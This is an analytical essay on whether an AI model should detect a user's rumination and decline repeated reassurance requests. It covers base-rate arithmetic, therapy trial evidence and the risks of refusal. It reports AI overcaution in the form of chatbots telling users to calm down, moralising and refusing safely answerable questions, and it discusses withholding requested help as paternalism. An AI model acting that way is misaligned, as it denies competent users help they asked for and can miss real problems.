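Even if a detector is accurate, most of its flags can be wrong when what it looks for is rare. Suppose, in an invented example, that 30 out of 1,000 emotional conversations are ruminative. A detector with 80% sensitivity (also called recall) flags 80% of the ruminative conversations. If it also has 95% specificity, it leaves 95% of the others unflagged.

| | Ruminative | Not ruminative | Total |
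|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24 | about 48 | about 72 |
| Not flagged | 6 | about 922 | about 928 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The detector wrongly flags only 5% of the conversations that aren't ruminative, but there are so many of these that only about one flag in three is right. OpenAI makes the same point about its own classifiers by comparing them to a test for a rare disease, which can be highly accurate and still flag more healthy people than sick ones.

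Utsa's precision depends heavily on the mix of posts. It was 93% in a test where half the posts came from anxiety forums. The model correctly did not flag 94% of the general posts, but if only 3% of all posts had come from anxiety forums, its precision would have been about 30%.

Nobody knows what share of conversations are ruminative, and it surely depends on which ones a designer counts. If 300 of the 1,000 were ruminative, the same detector would be right about 87% of the time. This is a reason to wait until a user has repeated a question before judging whether she is ruminating, since rumination should be more common among users who repeat questions. The gain would probably be smaller than the arithmetic suggests, because harmless conversations with repeated questions look more like rumination than harmless conversations in general, so the detector would mistake them for rumination more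 often.

### When a second sign helps

An assistant can also look for a second sign before drawing a conclusion. Suppose that half of ruminative conversations include a demand for certainty, compared with a tenth of the others. This sign would then be present in 12 of the 24 correctly flagged conversations and about five of the 48 or so mistakenly flagged ones. An assistant that required both signs would be right about 71% of the conversations it flagged, but it would catch only 12 of the 30 ruminative conversations instead of 24.

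This calculation assumes that the two signs are independent, meaning that a harmless conversation with the first sign is no more likely than any other harmless conversation to have the second. Signs from a single conversation are rarely independent, because one cause can produce several of them. If the assistant's first answer is vague, the twin may reword her question, ask whether it is sure, and thank it before raising another doubt. Fear of losing her job could lead her to do the same things.

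Suppose the demand for certainty appears in 40% of the mistaken flags, because whatever caused the first sign often causes the second. About 19 mistaken flags would then have both signs, compared with 12 correct ones. The assistant would be right only 38% of the time, barely better than with one sign. An assistant that found five signs in Maya's messages and multiplied their odds would become very confident without good reason.

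Evidence that doesn't depend on the assistant's own answers is more useful. If Maya is still asking whether her email was fine after her manager told her it was, a vague answer from the assistant can't be the reason.

### What the assistant cannot see

The assistant can't see whether Maya talked to her manager, how she felt an hour after its answer, or whom else she asked. If she stops writing after the sixth answer, she may have gone to lunch with a colleague or opened a different chatbot. These outcomes would be the assistant's best evidence of whether its answer had helped.

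People also leave out important events. Of the 77 Weibo users in Chen and colleagues' study who reported recent stressful events, about 10% had mentioned them in their posts. None of the 12 who had been fired had posted about it. People may tell a private assistant more than they post in public, but the twin could plausibly ask about her email without mentioning HR.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that 22% of people mentioned having sought support elsewhere, such as from friends, professionals or other digital sources. The other 78% may have asked nobody else, or may not have mentioned doing so. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts don't show how people acted on the advice. Sharma and colleagues similarly note that a user who regrets sending an AI-drafted message may never return to say so.

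These gaps affect the published error rates too. Researchers usually count a classifier as correct when its label matches that of a person who read the same text. If both label the twin a worrier, the mistake counts as a success. Phang and colleagues found that their classifiers' results correlated with users' survey answers, but a correlation across many users doesn't show that a classifier is right about any one of them. The human readers may also be unreliable. In the think-aloud study by Int-Veen and colleagues, raters' scores after the stress test had almost no relation to how much people said they were ruminating.

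### What memory or a question would add

Memory would let an assistant see that Maya asked about the same email on Monday, felt better, and came back on Tuesday with no new facts. This is stronger evidence than two signs in one conversation, because a single vague answer is less likely to explain it. The two days aren't fully independent, since an anxious temperament or a real dispute with her manager could affect both.

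Even without memory, an assistant can use more of the current conversation. Anthropic describes a user who asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. One Claude model changed its answer when the user pushed back. A later model said the texts weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. It could separate the texts from the worry because the user had mentioned both.

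By asking a question, an assistant can learn facts that no detector could infer. If it asks, "Has anything happened since you sent it, or is there something you have to do next?", the twin can mention the letter and her Friday deadline. Maya might say nothing has happened and she just can't stop thinking about it. Asking users for facts is probably more reliable than asking them to diagnose themselves, since half of the people with health anxiety whom Halldorsson and Salkovskis interviewed saw no difference between support and reassurance.

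An assistant that remembers a user won't necessarily ask follow-up questions. In one of the datasets that Chu and colleagues analysed, 110 people talked weekly for four weeks with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4.1 and remembered earlier sessions. It asked distressed users progressively fewer follow-up questions. The dataset had no version without memory for comparison, so memory may not have been the cause. But designers can't assume that an assistant will get better at checking its impressions as it stores more information about a user.

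### The privacy cost of a guess

When an assistant infers that Maya is ruminating, it creates information about her mental state that she never chose to disclose and that may be false. With the illustrative detector, two out of three such inferences would be wrong.

Privacy protections limit this risk but also make rumination harder to detect. Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single conversations, so they would have missed Maya's return on Tuesday. Phang and colleagues followed users over time by linking classifier results to internal account identifiers. No human read the conversations, and the researchers kept only the category labels. This protects what people wrote, but a label such as "potentially dependent" can itself be sensitive when attached to an account.

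Other people may also learn what an assistant has inferred about a user. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a feature that would let adults choose a trusted contact to notify when they may need support, and said that parents already received safety notifications about their teenagers. Such notifications may justify some false alarms when a life could be at risk, but they would be much harder to justify for someone who keeps asking about an email.

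Agarwal and colleagues warn that this kind of analysis can identify or label vulnerable people. Utsa argues that any screening tool should require explicit consent, separate from a platform's terms of service, and let people contest its conclusions. Utsa also wants protections against using such predictions in decisions about jobs, insurance or education. The protection for jobs would matter to the twin if her employer provided the assistant and could read its notes, because the people investigating her might then learn that it had inferred she was anxious.

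An assistant can use a tentative judgement to shape its next reply without saving it. If it keeps notes, it could restrict them to what the user has said, such as "asked about the email to her manager on Monday and Tuesday." Maya could correct that note if it were wrong. The note "seeks reassurance" would be harder for her to disprove, because asking the assistant to reconsider could look like seeking more reassurance.

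## The evidence for acceptance-oriented responses

Suppose the assistant tentatively decides that Maya is ruminating and that another reading of her email won't help. It could give an acceptance-oriented response, which helps her leave the question unresolved and return to what matters to her. Or it could keep discussing the problem but help her think about it more usefully. Therapists have built treatments on both ideas and tested them in randomised trials. But the participants had agreed to a treatment and had weeks to practise it, whereas Maya has only asked a question about an email.

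Most of the trials report an effect size, written *d* or *g*. This is usually the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary from person to person. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A large effect can still be unimpressive if the comparison was weak. Beating a waiting list is much easier than beating another good therapy, because people on a waiting list get no treatment. A therapy may beat a waiting list only because its patients had a sympathetic listener and some hope of getting better.

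### Detached mindfulness and worry postponement

Wells's metacognitive therapy (MCT) aims to change how people respond to their thoughts, rather than the content of those thoughts. An assistant could fairly easily suggest two of its techniques.

Detached mindfulness means noticing a thought and doing nothing further with it. Schaich, Heikaus and colleagues (2018), in *PRO\*MDD Study Protocol*, describe the aim as experiencing thoughts and images as temporary events that need no analysis, suppression or distraction. Maya would notice the thought "That sounded rude" and carry on with her report while the thought was still there. Therapists teach this skill with metaphors and exercises. Detached mindfulness differs from the distraction tasks in the rumination experiments, where people thought about clouds and trumpets. If the assistant told Maya to think about something else, it would be recommending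 distraction.

In worry postponement, a person puts off a worry until a set time later in the day, when she can return to it if she still wants to. *Brief Metacognitive Therapy for Emotional Distress in Adult Cancer Survivors* (Fisher, Byrne and colleagues, 2019) describes this as an experiment that tests the patient's belief that she can't control her worrying. If Maya manages, even partly, to put off worrying about the email until six o'clock, she has some evidence against that belief. The technique doesn't require her to find out whether the email was rude.

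The best evidence that MCT can do better than an established treatment comes from a clinic in Denmark. In *Metacognitive Therapy versus Cognitive Behaviour Therapy in Adults with Major Depression*, Callesen, Reeves and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 174 adults to MCT or to cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which patients challenge negative thoughts and schedule more rewarding activities. Nineteen then withdrew consent, leaving 155. The same two therapists delivered both treatments. They could offer up to 24 sessions, but patients averaged only 5.5 sessions of MCT or 6.7 of CBT.

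By the end of treatment, 74% of the MCT patients had recovered, compared with 52% of the CBT patients. Six months later, the figures were 74% and 56%. Patients counted as recovered if they scored 11 or less on a 63-point depression questionnaire and had improved by at least ten points. Those who dropped out counted as not recovered.

The trial's other main measure, a depression rating by interviewers who didn't know each patient's treatment, showed no significant difference. Callesen and colleagues point out that over half of each group scored 0 or 1 on it after treatment, which left little room for one group to do better. That is a reasonable explanation, but the patients did know which treatment they had received, and this could have influenced their questionnaire answers.

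Wells was the trial's chief investigator and supervised the MCT, and one of the two therapists treated about 69% of the patients. Still, CBT seems to have had a fair test. Both therapists had at least ten years' experience with CBT and much less with MCT. Independent CBT experts rated their competence in CBT at about 86%, while Wells rated their competence in MCT at 68%.

The trial doesn't show whether patients ruminated less after MCT than after CBT, which is a more serious gap for Maya's case. Callesen and colleagues had planned to measure rumination, but a clerical error left part of the questionnaire out of the assessment pack. Patients' belief that ruminating is useful did fall further after MCT than after CBT, as Wells's theory predicts.

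*Efficacy of metacognitive interventions for psychiatric disorders*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 21 MCT trials, found an effect of 1.84 against waiting lists and 0.43 against other forms of CBT. The second figure is a better guide to what MCT adds, but it may still be too high because many of the trials did not report how they kept assessors from knowing which treatment patients had received, whether therapists kept to the method, or what patients expected. An earlier meta-analysis, which Callesen and colleagues cite, found an advantage over CBT of about 0.7, but it covered a different set of trials.

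MCT can have very large effects compared with a waiting list. Hagen, Hjemdal and colleagues (2017), in *Metacognitive Therapy for Depression in Adults*, gave 39 depressed people either ten sessions of MCT or a ten-week wait. The effect size for depression was 2.51. Between 70% and 80% of the treated group recovered, compared with 5% of those who waited. Wells supervised this trial too. The improvement seems to have lasted, since Hagen and Kennair report a recovery rate of 70% three years later.

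An Australian trial with 48 patients, run by researchers unconnected with MCT's developers, found no significant difference between MCT and CBT. Both produced large improvements, with effect sizes of 1.12 for MCT and 0.96 for CBT. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate advantage for either treatment, and its therapists had much less training in MCT than in CBT.

Developers have good reason to run the first trials of their own treatment, because few other people know how to deliver it, but their enthusiasm may affect the results. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy*, which covers a different family of therapies, describes cases where the apparent advantage of one therapy shrank once researchers accounted for allegiance. It treats allegiance as a sincere belief in one's own methods, not as an attempt to skew the results.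 One remedy is for supporters of each therapy to plan and supervise their own side of the trial. Callesen and colleagues partly did this by having a CBT specialist with 35 years' experience supervise the CBT.

MCT also seems to have helped people whose fears are realistic. Fisher and colleagues argue that testing negative thoughts against evidence has limited value when the thoughts are accurate. They offered up to six sessions of MCT to 27 distressed cancer survivors, eight of whom had already had a recurrence. By the end, 16 or 17 of the 27 had recovered from their distress (the paper's abstract and table disagree). The average score for fear of recurrence fell from 108 to 60 on a 168-point scale. The study had no comparison group, so some participants might have improved anyway.

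MCT doesn't require the therapist to separate realistic thoughts from unrealistic ones, and *Transdiagnostic metacognitive therapy compared to disorder-specific cognitive behavioral therapy for anxiety disorders*, a trial protocol, cites research with cardiac patients in which this made MCT easier to apply than CBT. But the cancer survivors in this study had all finished their acute medical treatment before they started MCT, so doctors had already dealt with the urgent practical problem. Maya's twin still has a written response due on Friday, so the study doesn't show that the assistant could offer MCT techniques to both of them without working out whose fear is justified.

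### Acceptance and commitment therapy

A therapist using ACT might have Maya notice that she is having the thought "She thinks I'm rude," let herself feel anxious, and go to lunch with her colleagues anyway. In MCT, she would hope to stop going over the email, whereas in ACT, going to lunch counts as progress even if she thinks about the email throughout.

*Efficacy of cognitive behavioral therapy in treating repetitive negative thinking* (Stenzel, Keller and colleagues, 2025) combined 55 randomised trials, with 4,970 adults who had a diagnosed mental disorder, to measure how CBT affects worry and rumination themselves. It defined CBT broadly enough to include ACT, MCT and mindfulness. Treatment had a moderate effect, reducing repetitive negative thinking by 0.67 relative to the comparison groups, and worked about equally well on worry and rumination. In-person treatment had no significant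 advantage over other formats, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to deliver some of it through software.

Stenzel and colleagues also found a larger effect for treatments that specifically targeted worry or rumination (0.99) than for more general ones (0.56). ACT was among the specific treatments, but the comparison doesn't show that acceptance works better than discussing the content of a worry. They called a treatment specific if the researchers who tested it had explicitly said that it addressed repetitive negative thinking. MCT therefore ended up among the general treatments, even though its main purpose is to reduce worry and rumination, and standard CBT appeared in both categories. The figure of 0.99 combines ACT with worry exposure, CBT and several other methods, so it is weak evidence about ACT in particular.

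Three earlier meta-analyses found no significant difference between focused and general treatments. In depression, the effect on repetitive negative thinking was 0.53 for focused treatments and 0.63 for general ones. The corresponding effects were 0.69 and 0.58 in anxiety, and 0.50 and 0.52 in young people.

In the meta-analysis of young people by Bell and colleagues, treatments aimed at changing the process of repetitive thinking had an effect of 0.85, while those aimed at changing the content of negative thoughts had an effect of only 0.13. This is better support for Wells and the ACT theorists than anything in the comparison of specific and general treatments. If it applies to adults like Maya, an assistant that keeps correcting her view of the email is taking the less promising approach.

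Bell and colleagues give mindfulness and acceptance as examples of changing the process, but a person can also change how she thinks about a problem while continuing to work on it.

### Rumination-focused therapy and concreteness training

In rumination-focused CBT, which Watkins designed, patients learn to recognise the warning signs of rumination and practise other responses until these become habits. The responses include relaxation, self-compassion, problem-solving and concrete thinking.

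Concreteness training teaches only the last of these. Funk, Kopf-Beck and colleagues (2023) describe a smartphone version in *Does an app designed to reduce repetitive negative thinking decrease depression*. Users compare abstract and concrete ways of thinking about a difficult situation, practise the concrete way in daily life, and make if-then plans for using it. Maya's plan might be, "If I start asking why I always come across like this, I'll ask what I was doing when I wrote the email." She would still be thinking about the email, but she would be asking a question she can answer.

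Funk and colleagues report that, in several randomised trials, face-to-face rumination-focused CBT reduced rumination and depressive symptoms and helped prevent relapse in adults and adolescents with a history of depression. In a 2012 trial of concreteness training, Watkins and colleagues found that depressed patients who received the training with a therapist's guidance had less depression and less repetitive negative thinking than patients who received only their usual treatment.

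An assistant is more like an app than a therapist, and trials of apps have had conflicting results. Edge, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effects of a Self-Help Mobile Phone App on Worry*, found that a rumination-focused app helped young people. Funk, Kopf-Beck and colleagues (2025), in *Can an app designed to reduce repetitive negative thinking decrease depression*, found no benefit from two similar apps in the RETHINK trial. Both teams built on earlier trials by Topper and by Cook, which used internet courses. Participants in all four trials had high levels of worry or rumination.

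| Trial | Participants | Treatment | Result compared with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topper and colleagues | Adolescents with no current depressive or anxiety disorder | Group sessions, or an internet course with a therapist's feedback | Less worry and rumination (*d* of 0.53 to 0.89), and fewer new cases of depression and generalised anxiety over a year |
| Cook and colleagues | 235 university students | Internet course, with or without guidance | 34% lower risk of depression |
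| Edge and colleagues | 236 people aged 16 to 24 | App without guidance, which asked for mood ratings five times a day | After six weeks, 2.9 points lower on a rumination scale and 4.0 points lower on a worry scale |
| Funk and colleagues | 365 people aged 16 to 22 | One of two apps without guidance: a full version, or concreteness training only | No significant difference in depression, anxiety, worry or rumination |

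Funk and colleagues think their participants didn't practise enough. The participants completed an average of about three 15-minute exercises in six weeks, or about 45 minutes in total, while Topper's participants spent about 360 minutes on the internet course. If rumination is a habit, as Watkins believes, 45 minutes is unlikely to break it.

The lack of a therapist can't be the whole explanation, because Cook's students did about equally well with and without guidance. Edge's app had no therapist either, but it asked users about their mood and rumination several times a day, which may have reminded them to use it.

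Some of the RETHINK results fit the idea that practice matters. By week 18, depression had fallen further among people who used the full app a reasonable amount than in the waiting-list group. But people who keep using a self-help app may be more motivated, or less unwell, than those who give up, and fewer than half of all participants completed this final assessment. The concreteness app showed no benefit even among its regular users, although it had fewer of them and they differed from the other groups at the start.

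Watkins's own team ran the toughest test of individual techniques, the IMPROVE-2 trial, reported in *Investigation of active ingredients within internet cognitive-behavioral therapy for depression* (Watkins, Newbold and colleagues, 2023). In the trial, 767 depressed adults took an internet course with up to seven components, including concreteness training, thought challenging, relaxation, self-compassion and functional analysis. The researchers randomly assigned which components each person received, so they could compare everyone who had a given component with everyone who did not.

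On average, participants improved by nearly eight points on a 27-point depression scale. But concreteness training made no detectable difference, and neither did five of the other six components. The exception was absorption training, which helps people become immersed in rewarding activities. People who received it scored about half a point lower on the scale six months after treatment. That difference is very small and, with seven components and two time points, could be due to chance.

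Watkins and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit probably came from natural recovery and from things the components had in common, such as structure, active plans and the expectation of getting better. This counts against the idea that the right technique makes the difference. Concreteness training may still be useful, because most people who received it also received several other components, and a technique may add little to a package that already works. The study also measured depression over months, whereas Maya's assistant has the smaller aim of helping her get through an afternoon without asking again.

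Psychotherapy researchers have argued for decades about whether treatments work through their specific techniques or through factors they all share. Watkins and Newbold (2020), in *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works*, consider the question unresolved. They list the most important shared factors as a genuine relationship with the therapist, hope, and a convincing explanation of why the patient feels as they do and how the treatment will help. If these factors account for most of the benefit, they may matter more to an assistant's design than the choice between detached mindfulness and concrete questions.

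### Problem-solving therapy

Problem-solving therapy is an established treatment for depression, though it seems to contradict the advice to stop analysing. Patients practise the steps of problem-solving, from defining a problem to checking the result.

The therapy can work, even though analysis sometimes feeds distress, because it limits the analysis. Each step produces something the next step needs, and the patient can't finish without acting. A person who is ruminating tends to stay at the first step, redefining the problem or asking what it says about her. The therapy also changes what counts as a problem. Maya can list options and try one if she asks "Should I say something to my manager tomorrow?", but not if she asks "Was my email rude?" Concrete thinking of this kind also helped people solve problems in the laboratory.

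As with concreteness training, it has been hard to show that problem-solving is the ingredient that helps. *Components of smartphone cognitive-behavioural therapy for subthreshold depression among 1093 university students* tested it with the same type of design as IMPROVE-2, alongside self-monitoring, cognitive restructuring, behavioural activation and assertiveness training. Students' depression fell substantially over eight weeks, but including problem-solving or any other component made little difference to the size of the fall. Poor adherence is a less convincing explanation here than in RETHINK, since between 82% and 91% of students completed each component. *Long-Term Effects of Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy on Depression Prevention* also found no difference for any component after a year.

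Better evidence that action helps comes from behavioural activation, in which depressed people plan and carry out activities they value. Modern versions also teach patients to solve problems and to accept unpleasant feelings while they act. According to Schaich and colleagues, a meta-analysis of 26 trials found that behavioural activation reduced depression more than control conditions did and about as much as CBT. In a separate trial with 241 patients, it worked better than CBT for those with moderate or severe depression.

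Watkins and Newbold describe a study by Neil Jacobson and colleagues that compared parts of CBT with the full treatment. One group received only behavioural activation, which focuses on changing what patients do. A second also learned to challenge negative thoughts, and a third received the full treatment, which included work on patients' deeper beliefs about themselves. The first group improved about as much as the other two, and the three did not differ significantly. But with 50 patients each, the groups were far too small to settle the matter. Watkins and Newbold cite an estimate that a trial would need 274 patients per group to detect the smallest worthwhile difference.

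This means an assistant has less need to choose between helping a user accept a feeling and helping them solve a problem. Maya can feel anxious about her manager and still talk to her. Her twin can leave "What if I lose my job?" unanswered for an hour while she drafts her response. In both cases, accepting the uncertainty makes it easier to do something useful.

### From a course of therapy to a single reply

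Therapists usually prepare patients before suggesting that they leave a thought alone. In MCT, therapist and patient begin by working out together what keeps the patient's distress going. In the study of cancer survivors, therapists did this in the first session, then used questions to help patients see how worry, monitoring and avoidance contributed. By the third session of the Danish trial, patients rated the logic of their treatment at about 4.5 out of 5. When their therapist later declined to discuss whether a thought was true, they knew the reason and had agreed to the approach.

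Maya hasn't agreed to anything like that. She asked whether her email was rude, and a suggestion to notice the thought and let it pass could look to her like a refusal to answer. An assistant can offer a short explanation and ask whether it fits. That would provide a little of the "convincing explanation" on Watkins and Newbold's list, but a designer can't learn from the trials how well two sentences substitute for a session.

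An assistant's reply also lacks the practice that therapy provides. MCT is brief for a psychotherapy, but five or six one-hour sessions give patients time to try a technique, fail at it and try again. Patients in the Danish trial also did attention exercises throughout treatment. The RETHINK participants had an app of exercises and 45 minutes of practice, and they did no better than people on a waiting list. Maya can read a single reply in less than a minute. If the assistant suggests postponing the worry until six o'clock, she will probably try it once at most.

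Therapists also find out how their patients responded. Patients in the Danish trial filled in the depression questionnaire at every session, and their scores helped decide when treatment should end. If worry postponement had made someone more anxious, the therapist could have tried something else the following week. Unless Maya comes back and tells it, the assistant won't know whether she postponed the worry, asked another chatbot or spent the evening feeling dismissed.

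The researchers also selected their patients carefully. Callesen and colleagues assessed 274 people and excluded 100, 78 of them because depression wasn't their main problem. Hagen and colleagues conducted 105 diagnostic interviews and excluded 66 people. The published effects therefore show what happens when trained assessors give a treatment to people it suits. An assistant has only a few messages to go on, and it will sometimes suggest detached mindfulness to someone who needs an employment lawyer. The trials provide little evidence about the harm this could do. Callesen and colleagues monitored suicidality, self-injury and death, and reported none, but they would not have counted a missed deadline at work as an adverse event.

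*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* provides some evidence that a single conversation with a chatbot can help. But its users knew they were taking part in an exercise about their breakup and had set aside time for it. The chatbot also worked by contradicting a painful belief, so the results aren't very relevant to the techniques from MCT or ACT.

Together, the trials give an assistant reasonable grounds to offer Maya a way to set the question aside, or a more concrete question to work on, and to let her choose. They give it much weaker grounds to impose either one. In all of these treatments, the therapist gives the patient something else to do and explains it, rather than just withholding an answer, and the patient can say at the next session that it didn't work.

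## The risks of declining to engage with the stated problem

Declining to engage with Maya's stated problem goes further than the mild step of offering her another way to spend the afternoon. The assistant withholds the answer she asked for because it judges that giving it would sustain her distress. Unlike a therapist's patient, Maya hasn't agreed to this, so declining can do harm even if the assistant has read her correctly, and much more harm if it hasn't.

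### When the problem is real

Clinicians call this kind of mistake diagnostic overshadowing when they wrongly attribute a patient's physical symptoms to a mental illness. Shefer, Henderson and colleagues (2014), in *Diagnostic Overshadowing and Other Challenges Involved in the Diagnostic Process*, interviewed 18 doctors and 21 nurses from emergency departments and psychiatric liaison teams at four UK hospitals. The staff described cases of varying seriousness in which mental illness, or something related to it, had led to a wrong diagnosis or late treatment. Hallyburton (2022), in *Diagnostic overshadowing*, analysed 25 publications and concluded that it probably contributes to the higher death rate among people with mental illness.

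A label also affects what staff do next. *Nurses' Experiences of Pain Management for Patients With Diagnosed Mental Health Conditions*, a systematic review, describes staff who assessed patients' pain quickly on admission but often treated it as less urgent once a "psychiatric label" was in place. These patients also received fewer pain assessments than others, so staff had fewer chances to notice their mistake. Similarly, an assistant that has decided the twin is a worrier has less reason to ask about her job, and it may take her mention of a letter as one more "what if."

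A history of false alarms makes an assistant more likely to dismiss a real problem. *Barking dogs seldom bite?* (Gonçalves Cerejeira, Burón et al., 2021) describes a 57-year-old man diagnosed with factitious disorder, in which people feign or induce illness. He came to an emergency department confused and disoriented, and the staff misdiagnosed him. The report attributes the error to the stigma of his psychiatric diagnosis. An assistant could make a similar mistake with a user who has asked about ten harmless emails, when the eleventh leads to a formal complaint.

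These studies show how overshadowing happens but not how often, and they concern physical illness. There is some evidence that the bias extends beyond physical illness. In *Although I'm mentally ill*, a study of patients' experiences, one participant with diagnoses of borderline personality disorder and cannabis abuse said they never had a chance with the youth welfare office or the court once the diagnosis came out. The researchers don't count this as overshadowing in the strict sense, but they think the same bias was behind it.

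People facing abuse, debt or dismissal from work can send messages that look like rumination. A woman might ask every evening whether she said something to make her partner angry. She may be seeking reassurance, since the question is about the past and has no certain answer. But she may also be living with someone who punishes her for small things, and learning to let the thought pass could then help her put up with treatment she needs to get away from. A man who keeps asking whether he will lose his flat may be imagining the worst, or he may have a court letter he hasn't opened.

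Delay makes problems like these worse, because interest builds up on a debt and the deadline for challenging a dismissal passes. Acceptance can add to the delay by making the person calm enough to put off acting. This would fit the finding that, among people whose stress was controllable, those who were better at reappraisal were more depressed.

The two possible mistakes therefore do different amounts of harm. Suppose that wrongly declining to help the twin does ten times as much harm as giving Maya an unnecessary sixth reading, and let *p* be the probability that the user is ruminating. Declining does less expected harm only if 10 × (1 − *p*) is smaller than *p*, which means *p* must be above 10/11, or about 91%. If the harm is three times as great, the threshold is 75%. These ratios are invented, as was the detector that was right 71% of the time when it required two independent signs,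 but that detector would fall short of both thresholds.

An assistant can find out more before it decides whether to engage with the stated problem. In *General practitioners' experiences of providing somatic care*, family doctors said that preventing overshadowing, in which physical symptoms are attributed to mental illness, took extra time during and after appointments. One advised taking the symptoms seriously and doing a physical examination. An assistant can ask about recent events and deadlines in very little time. Asking won't catch everything, because a woman who is being abused may not describe it as abuse, or may be afraid that her partner reads her messages.

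### When the user feels dismissed

Even if Maya has no real problem at work, she may feel that the assistant has brushed her off. *Perceived Emotional Invalidation, Psychological Distress and Relationship Satisfaction in Couples* defines perceived invalidation as an exchange in which someone expresses an emotion and takes the response to mean that the emotion is incorrect or inappropriate. By this definition, even a kindly worded reply can be invalidating. The paper cites several studies that link perceived invalidation to symptoms of depression, anxiety and stress. These are associations, and people who are already distressed may be quicker to notice a dismissal.

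*The who and what of validation* (Kuo, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2022) summarises theory and earlier research that link validation to a reduction in negative emotion and invalidation to an escalation. The paper says it was unclear whether this holds for every emotion, or equally for people who find their emotions hard to manage. An assistant therefore can't assume that a dismissive reply would affect Maya's shame in the same way as her anxiety.

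The effect on what people disclose may matter more. *Disclosure of Sexual Victimization* examined how invalidation and shame affect whether people disclose again. Participants in the invalidation condition reported *less* shame, and the researchers suggest that these participants may have been less honest about their feelings. The researchers also cite an experiment in which people who received validation reported more distress the next day than people whose disclosures had been challenged. Validation may have made it easier to feel and admit distress, or being challenged may have helped, as a cognitive therapist might expect.

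If the first reading is right, a user's silence about her fear is weak evidence that declining to discuss it helped. She may have stopped worrying, or she may have decided not to bring it up again. If the assistant had dismissed the twin's fourth message, she might not have mentioned the letter in her fifth.

An ACT therapist would answer that acceptance is the opposite of invalidation, because it makes room for the feeling. The assistant can treat Maya's anxiety as understandable without taking a position on whether the email was rude. That answer is good in principle, but Maya asked about the email, and if she gets only sympathy, she may reasonably feel that the assistant is avoiding her question.

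### Complaints about being told to calm down

ChatGPT users have already objected to similar behavior. According to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's New Update Will 'Reduce the Cringe' Factor*, some complained on Reddit that the chatbot made them feel "infantilized" by assuming they were panicking when they just wanted information. It kept telling them to "take a breath" and "stop spiraling," and some cancelled their subscriptions.

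OpenAI responded in March 2026 with an update to ChatGPT's most-used model. *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the company's announcement, acknowledged that the previous model could come across as overbearing or make "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions." It said the new model would use fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath." It also said the old model had sometimes refused questions it could have answered safely, or moralised before answering them.

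One of OpenAI's examples is a user who asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. The old model's answer began by telling the user that they weren't broken, although they hadn't suggested they were. OpenAI calls this unnecessary and unhelpful, and says the new model goes straight to the answer. But the new answer also gives reassurance the user didn't ask for, though less abruptly. Its first sentence mentions that there usually isn't anything wrong with people who struggle to date there, and it later tells the user, "You might not be the problem."

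Complaints on Reddit show that people notice when an assistant comments on their mental state, and that some resent it. The complaints don't show how many users felt this way, or whether the model had misjudged them. Someone who wants reassurance will probably be annoyed not to get it, even if withholding it is good for them.

A company is more likely to hear about refusals to engage than about help that may prolong distress. A user who gets a sixth interpretation of the same email has little reason to complain, whereas a user who is told to breathe instead may cancel. Complaints can also push a company the other way, as when OpenAI withdrew an overly validating update in April 2025. In either case, complaints don't show whether users were better off the next day.

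Most of the quoted complaints are about the unrequested calming language, not the loss of an answer. An assistant can avoid much of this risk by not commenting on the user's emotional state. Whether to reread the email is a separate decision, and the assistant can decline because Maya hasn't changed the email, without referring to her psychology.

### Whether declining is paternalistic

Some people would object to declining even if it reliably reduced distress. Their argument can be set out in four premises:

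1. Maya is a competent adult.
2. She has clearly asked for something that is lawful and harms nobody else.
3. She will bear the consequences of getting it or not getting it.
4. Nobody should withhold help from a competent adult for her own good when she has asked for it and will bear the consequences.

It follows that the assistant should read the email again.

The first premise is sound. Anxiety doesn't make a person incompetent, and most people with OCD manage most of their decisions well. Someone might have less control over a particular request, as some Reddit users in Barkhuff's study reported, but an assistant can't tell that about Maya from six messages.

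It is less clear what the user has asked for. She wants an assessment of an email, but she has already had five. She also wants the assistant to be certain, and it would be dishonest for it to claim certainty it doesn't have, whatever the effect on her mood. Her wishes may also conflict over time, if she wants an answer at two in the morning and later wishes she had gone to bed.

The third premise is mostly true, and the assistant should therefore be cautious about its own judgement. If it wrongly decides that a user is ruminating and doesn't help with her problem, she may lose her job, a harm the assistant doesn't share.

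The fourth premise is the most doubtful. A friend who won't read an email for the sixth time doesn't restrict Maya's freedom, since she can still ask someone else. A critic could reply that an assistant is more like a tool than a friend, and a dictionary that closed itself after five look-ups would be defective. The dictionary comparison is strongest when the assistant hides its reasons. If it pretends it can't help, or keeps changing the subject, Maya can't judge whether it is right. But she can disagree and insist if it tells her that the email hasn't changed and neither has its opinion.

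A different defence is that people may endorse limits on their own reflection. Before sailing past the Sirens, Ulysses told his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore him if he begged for release. Suppose Maya had told the assistant on Monday, "Don't let me keep asking about emails I've already sent." If it reminded her of this on Tuesday, it would be acting on her own decision, even if the reminder irritated her.

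The assistant has to distinguish between a limit Maya has actually endorsed and one it guesses she would endorse if she thought about it, because such a guess could justify almost any refusal. Even a real instruction can go out of date, since Maya, unlike Ulysses, can't be sure that the danger will be the same when she reaches it. If a letter from HR arrives on Wednesday, the rule she set on Monday no longer fits.

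Settings are one way to get users' real endorsement. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, recommends that companies let all users adjust a chatbot's design features. Riskier features, such as follow-on questions, would be off until the user turned them on, and the default model would have limited sycophancy. A setting that limited repeated reassurance would fit this approach. But many people never change a default, so the developer would still be deciding for them.

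### Where a refused user goes next

People who seek reassurance excessively often respond to a refusal by asking someone else, as Halldorsson and Salkovskis's participants did. Maya doesn't need another person, because she can paste the email into a new chat, where an assistant without memory will give her a full answer. The assistant would then have lost its record of the first five answers, which was its best evidence that another one wouldn't help.

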